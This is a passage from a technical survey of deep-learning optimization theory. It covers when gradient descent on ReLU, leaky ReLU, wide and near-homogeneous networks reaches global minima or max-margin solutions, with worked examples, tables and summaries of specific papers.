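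| Two-layer convolutional, linear or ReLU | The same | Possibly not even a local optimum |
| Diagonal, three or more layers, linear or ReLU | The same | Possibly not even a local optimum |

The two nearly opposite examples also illustrate the fifth row. If both neurons start at w = (0, 1) with v = 1, both are on for both examples and stay on. No small change to the weights then improves the margin, because each neuron would first have to switch off for one example. The normalized margin is again 0.125, with both neurons in use.

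In the sixth row, Vardi and colleagues use a linear network that applies one filter w to two patches of the input and weights the results by v. With one training example, the network's score is wᵀMv for a fixed matrix M, and every pair of singular vectors of M with a positive singular value gives a KKT point. In their construction, M has singular values 1 and √32. Gradient flow starts exactly on the pair for singular value 1 and stays on it, so the normalized margin is 0.5 instead of the maximum, 2.83.

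Such starts are special. Vardi and colleagues say that, except for the two-layer ReLU network, they do not show how likely random starts are to reach the bad points. They also prove a weaker property for linear networks of any depth, even with shared weights. Each layer of the limit is optimal given the others, so any improvement must change at least two layers at once.

Adding neurons does not remove KKT points that fall short of the maximum margin. *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem* (2025) proves that splitting neurons turns KKT points of a small network into KKT points of a wider one. If c₁² + c₂² = 1, replacing a neuron (w, v) by (c₁w, c₁v) and (c₂w, c₂v) changes neither the output nor the Euclidean norm of the weights. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous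 Neural Networks* (2026) study other training algorithms, which change the norm in the margin problem, but their guarantees for general homogeneous networks also establish only KKT points.

### Leaky ReLU networks on linearly separable data

*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves global optimality for a nonlinear network, analyzing training from initialization instead of assuming that it reaches a low loss. The network is f(x) = Σ aₖφ(wₖ·x) with the leaky ReLU φ(z) = max(z, αz), which multiplies negative inputs by α, a number between 0 and 1. The data must be linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every example x, the set also contains −x with the opposite label.

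On such data the best network is a linear classifier. Let γ be the largest normalized margin of a linear model. Because φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1+α)z, the correct-label scores of x and −x average to y(1+α)/2 · (Σ aₖwₖ)·x, where y = ±1 is the label of x. When the full weight vector has length 1, Σ aₖwₖ has length at most 1/2, so no network can have a normalized margin above (1+α)γ/4. Two neurons reach this value, one along the max-margin separator w* with a positive output weight and one along −w* with a negative output weight. Together they compute a linear function.

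A symmetric dataset can still have KKT points whose margin is below the maximum. Lyu and colleagues avoid them with a small random initialization. While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero and all examples have nearly the same influence, so each neuron turns toward μ or −μ, where μ is the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The network then behaves almost like one with two neurons, which converges to the maximum margin. They prove that a network with m neurons converges to the maximum margin with probability 1 − 2^−(m−1) if the initialization is small enough, under two technical assumptions, one on the data and one on the uniqueness of the flow.

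The failure probability is the chance that all the neurons fall into the same group, which is 50% for two neurons and 0.2% for ten. A network whose neurons all point along w* still classifies everything correctly, but its normalized margin is at most αγ/2. For α = 0.1 that bound is 0.05γ, compared with 0.275γ for the best network.

Without symmetry, the limit can be a linear classifier that falls short of the maximum. Lyu and colleagues take any linearly separable dataset and add three examples with label +1:

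- Hw*, far out along the max-margin separator;
- εw* + Kw⊥, where w⊥ is a unit vector perpendicular to w*;
- εw* − Kw⊥.

For large H and K and small ε, gradient flow from a small start converges to the classifier ½φ(w*·x), which has a linear decision boundary and a suboptimal margin. The first point pulls the neurons toward w* early in training. The other two points are nearly opposite and share a label, like Vardi's pair. A linear classifier has to give both a small score, whereas a nonlinear network can use different neurons for them. With m neurons, gradient flow converges to the linear classifier with probability 1 − 2^−m, which is 99.9% for ten neurons.

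### Infinitely many neurons

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) lets the number of neurons go to infinity and describes the network by a distribution over neuron directions, where each direction's mass is the squared length of the neurons pointing that way. The scores are linear in this distribution, so the margin problem becomes convex.

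At the optimum, some weighting of the examples makes the directions that carry mass at least as valuable as any other direction. With equal weights on Vardi's two examples, the direction (0, 1) has a value of 1/4, while a direction through one of the examples has a value of √17/8, about 0.52. Neurons in the second direction would grow about twice as fast and come to dominate. The two-neuron network has no neuron in that direction, but a network with neurons in every direction does.

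The theorem of Chizat and Bach has the following conditions:

- The width is infinite and training is gradient flow.
- At the start, neurons point in every direction, as with Gaussian weights. If all neurons start identical, they stay identical, and the limit is typically not optimal.
- Each neuron's output is homogeneous of order 2 and has a Lipschitz gradient. The squared ReLU qualifies, and the ordinary ReLU does not.
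- The network can fit any labels on the training inputs.
- The loss has an exponential tail, and its slope stays at least a fixed size on misclassified examples. It need not be convex.
- The normalized distribution of neurons converges, and so do the examples' relative weights in the gradient.

The limit then has the largest margin that any network of this type can reach. The condition on the slope serves the same purpose as Soudry's condition at minus infinity, which excluded the sigmoid loss. The last condition is the most serious limitation, because Chizat and Bach leave open whether the convergence happens. For the ordinary ReLU they have only a partial result, which requires a continuous data distribution and an assumption they call "arguably too strong".

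For finite networks, the theorem implies that the margin tends to the maximum as width and training time both go to infinity, in either order, but it gives no rate in width or time. Chizat and Bach prove a rate of log(t)/√t for the best margin reached in t steps, but only when training changes the sizes of the neurons and leaves their directions fixed. Lyu and colleagues report that Ji and Telgarsky extended the argument to finite networks whose width is exponential in the input dimension.

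The example with three added points does not contradict this theorem, even though a suboptimal limit becomes more likely there as the network gets wider. The two results take their limits in a different order. Lyu and colleagues first draw a finite set of neurons and then choose a starting scale small enough for that draw. Chizat and Bach fix the starting distribution and then let the number of neurons grow. Their theorem also does not cover the leaky ReLU, which has a kink.

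*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* extends an earlier theorem of Chizat and Bach to non-homogeneous activations, again when the initial neurons cover every direction. It still assumes that the flow converges to a distribution of finite size, so it does not apply to the logistic loss on data the network can fit, where the weights grow without bound.

### The lexicographic margin

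Several directions can share the maximum margin, which is the largest possible smallest score. Nacson and colleagues use the lexicographic margin to narrow the choice, keeping the directions with the largest second-smallest score, then, among those, the ones with the largest third-smallest, and so on. For a linear model, the max-margin direction is already unique.

Their theorem concerns the constrained path, which consists of the lowest-loss weights of each length ρ, as ρ goes to infinity. This differs from the optimization path, which is the sequence of directions that gradient descent visits. The proof supposes that the limit of the constrained path is not lexicographically best and shows that a better direction would then have a lower loss at some large ρ, which contradicts the choice of the lowest-loss weights. The same argument does not work for gradient descent, because its weights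 need not have the lowest loss of their length.

The network f(x) = w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ shows that the conclusion can fail for gradient descent. With the examples (1, 1) and (2, 3), both labelled +1, and weights of length 1, the first score is always 1 and the second is 2 + w₂². Every direction therefore has the maximum margin, and (0, 1) is lexicographically best because it gives the largest second score. On the constrained path, w₁ is zero at every length. Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, only the second example makes w₂ grow faster than w₁, and its influence dies out much faster than the weights grow. From w₁ = w₂ = 0.71, the second score divided by the squared length of the weights rises from 2.50 and levels off at about 2.52, short of the 3 reached at (0, 1).

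Even for the constrained path, the theorem needs more than the homogeneity that Nacson and colleagues require. Consider two weights and three examples, and let t = (1 − w₁/ρ)/2, which goes from 0 to 1 as the direction turns from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). Let the three scores be ρ^L times

1 − t²(1−t), 1 + t(1−t) and 2 + t.

At t = 0 these factors are 1, 1 and 2, at t = 1 they are 1, 1 and 3, and in between the smallest is below 1. The lexicographic maximum is therefore at t = 1. But close to t = 0, a tiny decrease in the first score gives a much larger increase in the second. When ρ^L is 100, the loss is 2·exp(−100) at t = 1 and 1.15·exp(−100) at t = 0.03. As ρ grows, the best t tends to 0, so the constrained path converges to the direction at t = 0 instead of the lexicographic maximum. The proof assumes that the best weights cannot increase the second score in this way.

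Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, give a condition under which the conclusion holds. They call a model's set of reachable score vectors stable if the lexicographic maximum can still be computed one score at a time when each step is slightly inexact. For stable sets, which include all convex polytopes, the lowest-loss vectors converge to the lexicographic maximum. They also construct an unstable set on which even the exact minimizers do not converge to it. On any set, the two smallest scores fall short of their lexicographic values by at most about log(N)/ρ^L for N examples. The other scores can be far below theirs for arbitrarily large ρ, even if the set is a line segment.

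## Whether training gets as far as fitting the data

The theorems on homogeneous networks assume the loss has fallen below a threshold, at which point the network classifies every training example correctly. Gradient descent on a linear model reaches this point from any initialization if the data are linearly separable. It may fail to do so on a ReLU network, even one with a single neuron.

### One ReLU neuron on linearly separable data

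Suppose f(x) = max(w·x, 0) and every example has the label +1. If w·x_n is negative for every n, all the outputs are zero, and they stay zero when w moves a little. The gradient is therefore zero, although the logistic loss is N log 2 for N examples. Such a starting point exists whenever the data are linearly separable, because if w* gives every example a positive score, −w* gives every example a negative one.

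The neuron is equivalent to a linear model in which an example with linear score u has the loss ℓ(max(u, 0)). This loss is flat for negative u, but Soudry and colleagues require a slope that is negative everywhere, so their lemma does not apply.

The share of bad starts depends on the data. The table gives the outcome of gradient flow from a random starting direction of w, for two pairs of points from earlier sections.

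| Two examples, both labelled +1 | Loss goes to 0 | Loss goes to 0.69 | Loss stays at 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) | 65% of starts | None | 35% |
| (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4) | 8% | 84% | 8% |

The first two inputs are 53 degrees apart. If the neuron is on for only one of them, moving w toward that input also raises the other's score, and the neuron eventually turns on for both. The inputs in the second row are nearly opposite, so moving w toward one lowers the other's score, and the neuron never turns on for it. Both pairs are linearly separable, but a single ReLU neuron trained on the second pair fails to reach the global minimum from 92% of starting points.

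### Why a leaky ReLU does not get stuck

The leaky ReLU, max(z, αz), has a positive slope everywhere. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues, 2017) uses this property in its proof for a network with 2k hidden neurons. Half of the neurons have output weight v and half have −v, and only the hidden layer is trained. Inputs have length at most 1, some vector w* satisfies y(w*·x) ≥ 1 for every example (x, y), and the loss is the average hinge loss.

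Moving the neurons with positive output weights along w* and the others along −w* raises every correct-label score at a rate of at least 2kαv, whatever the current weights are. The gradient is therefore nonzero as long as some example has a score below 1, so every critical point is a global minimum even though the loss is not convex in the weights.

Brutzkus and colleagues then bound the number of steps that SGD needs when it uses one example at a time and a constant step size η. Let W* be the list of all neurons' target directions, w* or −w*. Each step that changes the weights raises their inner product with W* by at least 2kηvα, while their squared length rises by less than 2η + 2kη²v². The inner product grows in proportion to the number of steps t and the length only like √t. Since an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, t has an upper limit. With v = 1/√(2k) and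 weights that start at zero, it works out to

(1 + 2/η)·‖w*‖²/α².

For a margin of 0.1 (so that ‖w*‖ = 10), α = 0.1 and η = 1, this is 30,000 steps, regardless of the number of neurons. In their experiment with 3,000 MNIST images of the handwritten digits 3 and 5, SGD reached a global minimum with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons.

The hinge loss reaches zero at finite weights, but the argument carries over to the logistic loss under gradient flow. With the same v and the largest linear margin γ, the projection on W* gives

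‖∇L‖ ≥ αγ (|ℓ′(u₁)| + … + |ℓ′(u_N)|),

which is the inequality for a linear model with γ reduced by the factor α. The rest of the linear proof then applies, and the loss goes to zero. In this nonlinear network, linear separability is enough on its own, with no condition on the width or the starting point.

As α goes to zero, the bound on the steps blows up. With a true ReLU, the result fails for every linearly separable dataset. Point every neuron along −w*, so that all neurons are off for the positive examples and on for the negative ones. Make the neurons with negative output weights longer than the rest, so that the negative examples get outputs below −1 and have no hinge loss. The positive examples have the output 0 and a loss of 1 each, and no small change of the weights affects that. If most of the examples are negative, the same construction works with the classes swapped. Either way,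 the result is a local minimum with an average loss of at least 1/2, at any width. (The paper prints "greater than 1/2", but one example and its reflection with the opposite label have no local minimum above exactly 1/2.)

Bad minima therefore exist in wide and narrow ReLU networks alike, but a random start may be much less likely to lead to one in a wide network. Brutzkus and colleagues calculate this for N orthogonal inputs, all with label +1. An SGD step on one input then leaves each neuron's response to the others unchanged. SGD fits an example if at least one neuron with a positive output weight is on for it at the start. Otherwise, the network's output for that example can never rise above zero. When the starting weights are random with symmetric signs, each such neuron is off with probability 1/2, so all k of them are off with probability 2^−k. SGD therefore succeeds with probability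 (1 − 2^−k)^N, which for 1,000 examples gives the following.

| Neurons with positive output weight | Probability that SGD reaches the global minimum |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 15 | 97% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

A width that grows like the logarithm of the number of examples is enough here.

### Three points that no line separates

With inputs at right angles, the on/off states at the start settle the outcome. In general, neurons switch on and off during training, and a theorem has to follow the whole run. Nguyen and colleagues do so for the three points from the first section (inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1) and the network

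f(x) = max(wx + b, 0) + max(−wx + b, 0) + g.

At the three inputs, the two neurons receive b, b + w or b − w. If |b| ≥ |w|, no two of these numbers have opposite signs, so the neurons are either both on for all three examples or both off for all three. The output is then the same for all three examples, so the loss is at least 1.91, as in the dead region (b ≤ −|w|). Every weight setting that fits the data therefore lies in the region |w| > |b|, which Nguyen and colleagues call the active cone.

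Inside the cone, exactly one neuron is on at each outer point, and the correct-label scores are

- |w| + b + g for the two outer points,
- −2·max(b, 0) − g for the middle point.

These scores are linear in (|w|, b, g) on each side of b = 0, and the direction (2, 0, −1) gives all three examples a score of 1 on both sides. So the projection argument works again, and the loss goes to zero as long as training stays in the cone.

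Gradient flow always stays there. Let B be the size of the loss slope at an outer point and A its size at the middle point. Then

d|w|/dt = 2B, db/dt = 2B − 2A (without the term 2A if b < 0), dg/dt = 2B − A.

The difference |w| − b never decreases, so the path cannot leave through the side b = |w|. The sum |w| + b can decrease only while b is positive, and the sum is then far from zero, so the path cannot reach b = −|w| either.

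A finite step can jump over that boundary. From (w, b, g) = (0.2, 0.1, 2), a step with η = 1 leads to about (0.38, −1.52, 1.28), where both neurons are off for all three examples, and the loss can never again fall below 1.91. With η = 0.1, the same start leads to zero loss. Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a constant step never leaves the cone if it starts there and either

- η ≤ |w|/2 at the start, or
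- η ≤ 1 and 2g < |w| + b at the start.

The starting loss in this example is 2.50, well above the 0.69 threshold for the homogeneous-network theorems and above the loss of 1.91 in the dead region. A high starting loss therefore does not mean that a run will fail.

If b > |w|, both neurons are on for all three examples and their effects on w cancel, so w stands still. The weights b and g move together, with g − b/2 constant, until the common output reaches log 2 or b comes down to |w|. Under gradient flow, training enters the cone exactly when w ≠ 0 and

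g − b/2 + 5|w|/2 > log 2

at the start. Otherwise it stops at a bad local minimum outside the dead region. The corresponding result of Nguyen and colleagues for finite steps adds conditions on η like those above.

| Start (w, b, g) | Where it lies | Outcome under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | In the cone | Loss goes to 0 |
| (1, 2, 0) | b > \|w\| | Enters the cone, loss goes to 0 |
| (1, 2, −1) | b > \|w\| | Stops near (1, 1.08, −1.46), loss 1.91 |
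| (0, 2, 0) | b > \|w\| | w stays at 0, loss 1.91 |
| (1, −2, 0) | Dead region | Only g moves, loss 1.91 |

If w and b are initialized as independent Gaussians of equal variance, the starting point lies in the cone with probability 1/2 and in the dead region with probability 1/4. If b is initialized to zero, as is common for biases, every starting point with w ≠ 0 lies in the cone.

For runs that stay in the cone with a constant step, Nguyen and colleagues give the exact limit:

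(|w|, b, g) = (2, 0, −1)·log t + (log(η²/3), 0, log(3/η)) + a remainder that vanishes.

The loss rate follows from the update rules. Since |w| grows like 2 log t, each step adds about 2/t, which requires B = 1/(ηt). Since g falls by about 1/t per step, A must be 3/(ηt). For large scores the loss nearly equals the size of its slope, so the total loss is 2B + A = 5/(ηt). The bias b can hover around zero only if its upward and downward steps balance, so with A = 3B, b is positive in about one step out of three. The middle point's score stays log 3 below that of the outer points, and the boundary between the classes tends to |x| = 1/2, halfway between the examples.

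The result depends heavily on the symmetry between the two neurons. If their input weights w₁ and w₂ can differ, even gradient flow can leave the corresponding cone, and training can also get trapped outside the dead region. In that case, Nguyen and colleagues prove convergence only from starts close to the max-margin direction and far from the origin. They require a component of at least 45.1 along that direction, and at that threshold a start exactly on the line already has a loss of about 0.0000009. Their region includes some starts that misclassify data, but only ones with very large weights.

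They also trained 30 networks with 16 hidden neurons on 64 MNIST images of the digits 4 and 7. In 23 runs the network fitted the data within 32 steps. In the other seven, every neuron ended up off for every image. All seven failures had a trainable output layer and a step size of at least 0.02. The images are linearly separable, and in all 30 runs the initial on/off pattern was compatible with a perfect classifier, so the large steps are a more likely cause of the failures than the starting points.

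### Very wide networks

For general data, most proofs that training reaches a global minimum rely on a very large number of neurons. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018) proved that gradient descent from a random start converges to a global minimum at a linear rate (the error shrinks by a constant factor per step) for two-layer ReLU networks with the squared loss, if no two inputs are parallel and the network is wide enough. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, report that this theorem needs a width of order n⁶/δ³ for n examples and a failure probability δ. Their own theorem, for the logistic loss, needs a width that grows only like the logarithm of n.

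They train the first layer of

f(x) = (1/√m)·(a₁·max(w₁·x, 0) + … + a_m·max(w_m·x, 0)),

where the inputs have length 1, each a is +1 or −1 and stays fixed, and the entries of each w start as independent standard Gaussians. For any input, about half of the neurons are on. If each of those moves a distance r in its most useful direction, the output changes by about √m·r/2. With 10,000 neurons, a change of 1 takes only r = 0.02.

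Such small weight changes switch few neurons on or off. At the start, w·x is a standard Gaussian for every neuron, so only about 1.6% of neurons are within 0.02 of zero and could switch. When gradient descent trains only one layer, the other neurons' contribution to the output is linear in the weights. Training is then close to that of a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights at the start. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime.

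Ji and Telgarsky assume that these transformed inputs are linearly separable with a margin γ in the limit of infinite width. If the original data are linearly separable with margin γ₀, then γ can be γ₀/2, because moving every neuron along w* or −w* increases each example's margin through the half of the neurons that are active for it. Even if the original data are not linearly separable, some positive γ exists for any labels as long as no two inputs are parallel.

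Let q = √(2·log(4n/δ)) + log(4/ε). If the width is at least

65,536·q²/γ⁸

and the step size η is at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − 3δ, the average training loss over the first 32q²/(γ²ηε) steps is at most ε. At the smallest allowed width, no neuron moves farther than γ²/16.

The proof compares the weights W(t) with a target W̄ = W(0) + λU, where U is a direction of length at most 1 that separates the transformed inputs and λ = 4q/γ. Because the logistic loss is convex and the network is homogeneous in the trained layer, each step satisfies

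η·L(W(t)) ≤ ‖W(t) − W̄‖² − ‖W(t+1) − W̄‖² + 2η·L_t(W̄).

L is the average loss, and L_t is the loss of the linear model that uses the transformed inputs at step t. As long as the neurons stay close to their starting weights, L_t(W̄) is at most ε/4. Summing over T steps cancels the intermediate distances and bounds the average loss over those steps by λ²/(ηT) + ε/2, which equals ε when T = 2λ²/(ηε). This argument requires ℓ to be convex, but Soudry's lemma does not.

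The width the formula requires grows very slowly with the number of examples n. For 50,000 examples, δ = ε = 0.01 and a margin γ of 1/2, its largest possible value, the formula gives 2.3 billion neurons. For 5 billion examples it gives only 31% more. The margin has a much larger effect, since halving γ multiplies the width by 256. Ji and Telgarsky show that with random labels γ is at most 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9, in which case the width grows at least like n⁴.

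With the logistic loss, the weights cannot stay near their starting point indefinitely, because the global minimum is at infinity. The theorem therefore guarantees a small loss only for a limited number of steps. The theorem of Du and colleagues has no such limit, because the squared loss in their setting has a global minimum at finite weights close to the start.

The limited guarantee is still enough to establish the condition that Lyu and Li assume in their theorem. Setting ε just below 0.69/n brings the logistic loss under their threshold at some step. For the 50,000 examples above, this raises the required width to 5.7 billion neurons. The bound on the average loss holds for arbitrarily small steps, so it also applies to gradient flow. Once the loss is below the threshold, gradient flow drives it to zero by their theorem.

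Proofs for deeper networks use the same idea. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (2018), Zou, Cao and colleagues prove that, for binary classification with many loss functions, gradient descent and SGD reach global minima while the weights stay in a small region around their Gaussian initialization. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) bounds the gap between a deep ReLU network and its linear approximation. If the weights move by ω, one part of that gap is at most of order ω^(4/3), whereas the change in the linear approximation is proportional to ω, so that part of the gap is small by comparison when ω is small enough. According to Ji and Telgarsky, all results of this kind before theirs need widths that are polynomial in the number of examples, 1/ε or 1/δ.

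*When does gradient descent with logistic loss find interpolating two-layer networks?* (2020) also treats the logistic loss, and its proof also depends on which neurons are on for each example at the random start. The proof counts these neurons and calculates how the first gradient step changes them.

The method also needs a minimum width, because in a narrow network the transformed inputs may not be separable. Ji and Telgarsky give an example in d dimensions where the label depends on which of the first two coordinates is nonzero, whatever its sign. For d = 10,000 and at most 24 neurons, with probability 1/2 no direction separates the transformed inputs of four of these examples. The width their theorem requires for these data is many orders of magnitude larger, since the margin they prove is only 1/(60d). At widths between these two, gradient descent may well succeed, but proving it would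 require tracking neurons that move far from their starting weights.

### Structured data and a few neurons

Strong assumptions on the data can replace the large width. A dataset is orthogonally separable if any two inputs with the same label are at an acute angle and any two with different labels are at an obtuse angle. This condition is stricter than linear separability. The four points in the plane from the first section satisfy it. The inputs (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4) violate it because they share a label but are at an obtuse angle.

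Suppose a two-layer ReLU network has a hidden neuron w with a positive output weight v. Under gradient flow, its response to an example x changes at the rate

d(w·x)/dt = v·Σ |ℓ′(u_n)|·y_n·(x_n·x), summed over the examples for which the neuron is on.

Every term is positive if x has label +1, because x_n·x then has the same sign as y_n, and negative if x has label −1. So the neuron never turns off for a positive example or on for a negative one. Once it is on for one positive example, its response to all the others rises too, so it can't get stuck responding to only some of them, as the neuron in the opening example did. Neurons with negative output weights behave the same way on the negative class.

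Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, prove a convergence theorem for two or more classes, with both layers trained. The network needs only as many neurons as there are classes. The initial weights must be small enough and balanced, meaning that each neuron's input and output weight vectors have the same length. The theorem also sets conditions on the data and on the shape of the initial weights, and these depend on the number of classes. Under these conditions, the weights converge in direction to those of a network that classifies every example correctly. The hidden-layer outputs of each class end up on a single line, and the lines for different classes are at right angles.

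Min and colleagues call their assumption on the data strong, and report that simple real data meet it approximately. Raw images cannot meet it because pixel values are never negative, so no two images are at an obtuse angle. Subtracting an average image first can make some of the angles obtuse.

In regression, whether training fits the data can also depend on the signs and states of a few neurons. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, train both layers of a network with two ReLU neurons to reproduce a linear function of Gaussian inputs with the squared loss. The landscape has infinitely many non-strict saddle points. They prove that gradient descent avoids them if the initial weights are small enough, the two output weights start with opposite signs, and the number of examples is at least a constant times the input dimension. In their experiments, runs got stuck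 only when the output weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time. With ten neurons, all the signs agree in only 0.2% of starts.

*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 proof by Dana and colleagues that training reaches a global minimum on high-dimensional data. This happens because, with high probability, each example has at least one neuron that can fit it, and neurons that are on for an example stay on. Lai and colleagues use a similar condition. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, it requires the input dimension to be at least of order n², where n is the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so its input dimension is 3,072 and n² is 2.5 billion.

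### Required widths and starts compared with trained networks

The table lists what each guarantee from the starting point requires.

| Result | Data | Layers trained | Width | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brutzkus and colleagues, leaky ReLU | Linearly separable | First | Any | Any |
| Brutzkus and colleagues, ReLU | Inputs at right angles, one label | First | About log₂(2n/δ) neurons of each output sign | Random, symmetric |
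| Nguyen and colleagues | Three points on a line | Input weight and both biases | Two neurons | In the cone, or above it under further conditions |
| Du and colleagues, squared loss | No two inputs parallel | First | Of order n⁶/δ³ | Random |
| Ji and Telgarsky | Transformed inputs with margin γ | First | 65,536·q²/γ⁸ | Standard Gaussian, output divided by √m |
| Min and colleagues | Orthogonally separable | Both | One neuron per class | Small and balanced, with further conditions |

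For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, n⁶/δ³ is about 10³⁴. A network with the 2.3 billion neurons in Ji and Telgarsky's best case would need about seven trillion weights in its first layer alone for CIFAR-10 images. The fully connected layers of AlexNet, the image classifier from the section on homogeneous networks, have 4,096 neurons. These theorems give sufficient widths, so they don't rule out success at much smaller widths, but they don't explain it either.

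The wide-network proofs also rely on an on/off pattern that hardly changes, and in at least one small network it keeps changing. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden neurons on 256 MNIST images of the digits 3 and 5 for 10,000 steps, once with a trainable output layer and once with output weights fixed at ±1/4 (1/√m for m = 16). Both runs fitted every training image. In each run, they followed one image per class over the last 150 steps, choosing the image whose pattern had changed most often earlier in training. The pattern changed at every step for all four images, and one image went through 56 different patterns.

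That selection favours images whose ReLU inputs keep changing sign, so the result is weak evidence about the average image. But a few such images are enough to violate the premise of Soudry's corollary for a single trained layer, which assumes that no ReLU input changes sign after some time. The loss in both runs still fell at about the rate that the theory predicts for homogeneous networks, like 1/t with fixed output weights and like 1/(t log t) with trainable ones.

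## Biases, residual connections and other departures from homogeneity

Lyu and Li's theorem shows that the loss goes to zero once it has fallen below a threshold, but only if the network is homogeneous. Biases after the first layer break this property. Residual connections also break it, because the path that adds a layer's input to its output passes through fewer weights. Normalization layers and softmax attention keep their outputs bounded no matter how large their own weights become. In most of these cases, Euler's identity, which the proof relies on, no longer holds.

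### The intercept of a linear classifier

A bias causes a version of this problem even in the linear model. Soudry's theorem treats a bias b as one more weight, so the weights converge in direction to the solution that minimizes ‖w‖² + b² among those that give every example a score of at least 1. The standard support vector machine minimizes ‖w‖² alone, and Nacson and colleagues point out in their paper on lexicographic margins that the two solutions differ.

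With two examples on a line, x = 1 labeled +1 and x = −10 labeled −1, the standard support vector machine puts the boundary halfway between them, at −4.5, with w = 2/11 and b = 9/11. Minimizing w² + b² under the same margin constraints gives w = b = 1/2 and a boundary at −1, which is 2 away from the positive example and 9 away from the negative one. Gradient descent drives the loss to zero and moves the boundary to −1.

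Nacson and colleagues remove the penalty by replacing b with b², so that f(x) = wx + b². The standard separator then gives both examples a margin of m when w = 2m/11 and b² = 9m/11. In the squared length, w² + b², the first term grows like m² and the second only like m, so the intercept adds relatively little when m is large. In this example, the shortest weights with a margin of m coincide with the standard separator once m reaches 2.75. Because b² cannot be negative, a negative intercept requires a term such as b² − c².

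### Sums of networks with different depths

The model wx + b² is a sum of a part of order 1 and a part of order 2. Nacson and colleagues prove a theorem about all such sums, provided that each part has its own weights. If part k is homogeneous of order α_k, it needs weights of length m^(1/α_k)·‖w_k‖ to produce m times the score that it produces at w_k. The squared length of all the weights is therefore

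m^(2/α₁)‖w₁‖² + m^(2/α₂)‖w₂‖² + …, with α₁ < α₂ < …

As m grows, the first term dominates, so the minimum-norm weights make ‖w₁‖ as small as the data allow. If the deeper networks can give every example a score of at least 1 on their own, w₁ is zero in the limit and the shallowest network drops out. Nacson and colleagues call this surprising, since deeper networks are usually harder to train. They conjecture that the next shallowest network then drops out too, if the others can give every example a score of at least 1 without it.

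The theorem concerns the constrained path, which consists of the lowest-loss weights of each length, and not the path of gradient descent. The two paths differ for the model w + ab with a single positive example. The shortest weights with a score of m ≥ 1 have w = 1 and ab = m − 1, whereas gradient flow from w = 0 and a = b = 0.1 reaches a score of 100 with w = 4.6 and ab = 95.4. The share of the score from the shallow part, w, shrinks on both paths, but more slowly under gradient flow. If gradient flow starts from a = b = 0, the deep part, ab, has a zero gradient and never moves, so w alone takes the loss to zero.

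The intercept model behaves the same way. If b starts at zero, it stays there and the boundary remains at x = 0. From any other starting value, gradient flow moves the boundary to −4.5.

### Near-homogeneous networks

In a residual network, the short and long paths share weights, which Nacson and colleagues left to future work. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, handle this case by allowing a limited error in Euler's identity. They call a network near-homogeneous of order L if, for every training input,

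|θ·∇f − L·f| ≤ p′(‖θ‖),

where p is a polynomial of degree at most L with non-negative coefficients. Similar polynomials must bound the output and its gradient. Since p′ has degree at most L − 1, the error grows more slowly than the output can.

This definition covers fully connected networks with biases, smooth activations such as GELU and softplus, and ResNet and DenseNet without batch normalization. For these networks L is the number of layers.

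Let J again be the sum of the exponential losses and ρ = ‖θ‖. The argument that showed the gradient to be nonzero for homogeneous networks now gives

θ·(−∇J) ≥ J·(L·log(1/J) − p′(ρ)).

For a homogeneous network, p′ is zero and the right side is positive once J < 1. Here log(1/J) must also outweigh the error. Cai and colleagues therefore subtract an offset p_a(ρ) in the smoothed margin:

(log(1/J) − p_a(ρ)) / ρ^L.

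The offset is a polynomial of degree at most L − 1. They build it from the coefficients of p so that

ρ·p_a′(ρ) + p′(ρ) ≤ L·p_a(ρ).

The offset then absorbs the error p′, and the proof that the smoothed margin of a homogeneous network never falls carries over to this modified margin. It works as long as the numerator is positive, which requires

J < exp(−p_a(ρ)).

Cai and colleagues call this strong separability. The threshold tightens as the weights grow, and for a homogeneous network it returns to 1. If gradient flow satisfies the condition at some time, it satisfies it forever after, and three conclusions follow for definable networks:

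- The loss goes to zero at the same rate as for a homogeneous network of order L, and the modified margin rises while its ratio to the normalized margin tends to 1.
- The direction of the weights converges.
- The limiting direction is that of a KKT point of a margin problem, if the network is continuously differentiable and its gradient approaches a homogeneous function at large weights.

The margin problem in the third conclusion uses the network's homogenization f_H(θ; x), the limit of f(rθ; x)/r^L as r goes to infinity, which keeps only the fastest-growing part of the output. The problem is to find the shortest θ for which f_H gives every example a correct-label score of at least 1. The smoothness requirement excludes ReLU networks from this conclusion.

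The same results hold for gradient descent with any constant step size, but the network must be twice differentiable and the loss must start below a stricter threshold. For large steps, this threshold is inversely proportional to the step size.

Cai and colleagues prove that weights satisfying strong separability exist whenever the homogenization can fit the data, because one can scale up the weights that fit. This does not show that training reaches them. The condition also fails for some models whose loss goes to zero, because it requires the highest-order part of the network to classify every example correctly on its own. In the intercept model wx + b², that part is b², which has the same sign for both classes, so strong separability never holds.

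### A small residual network

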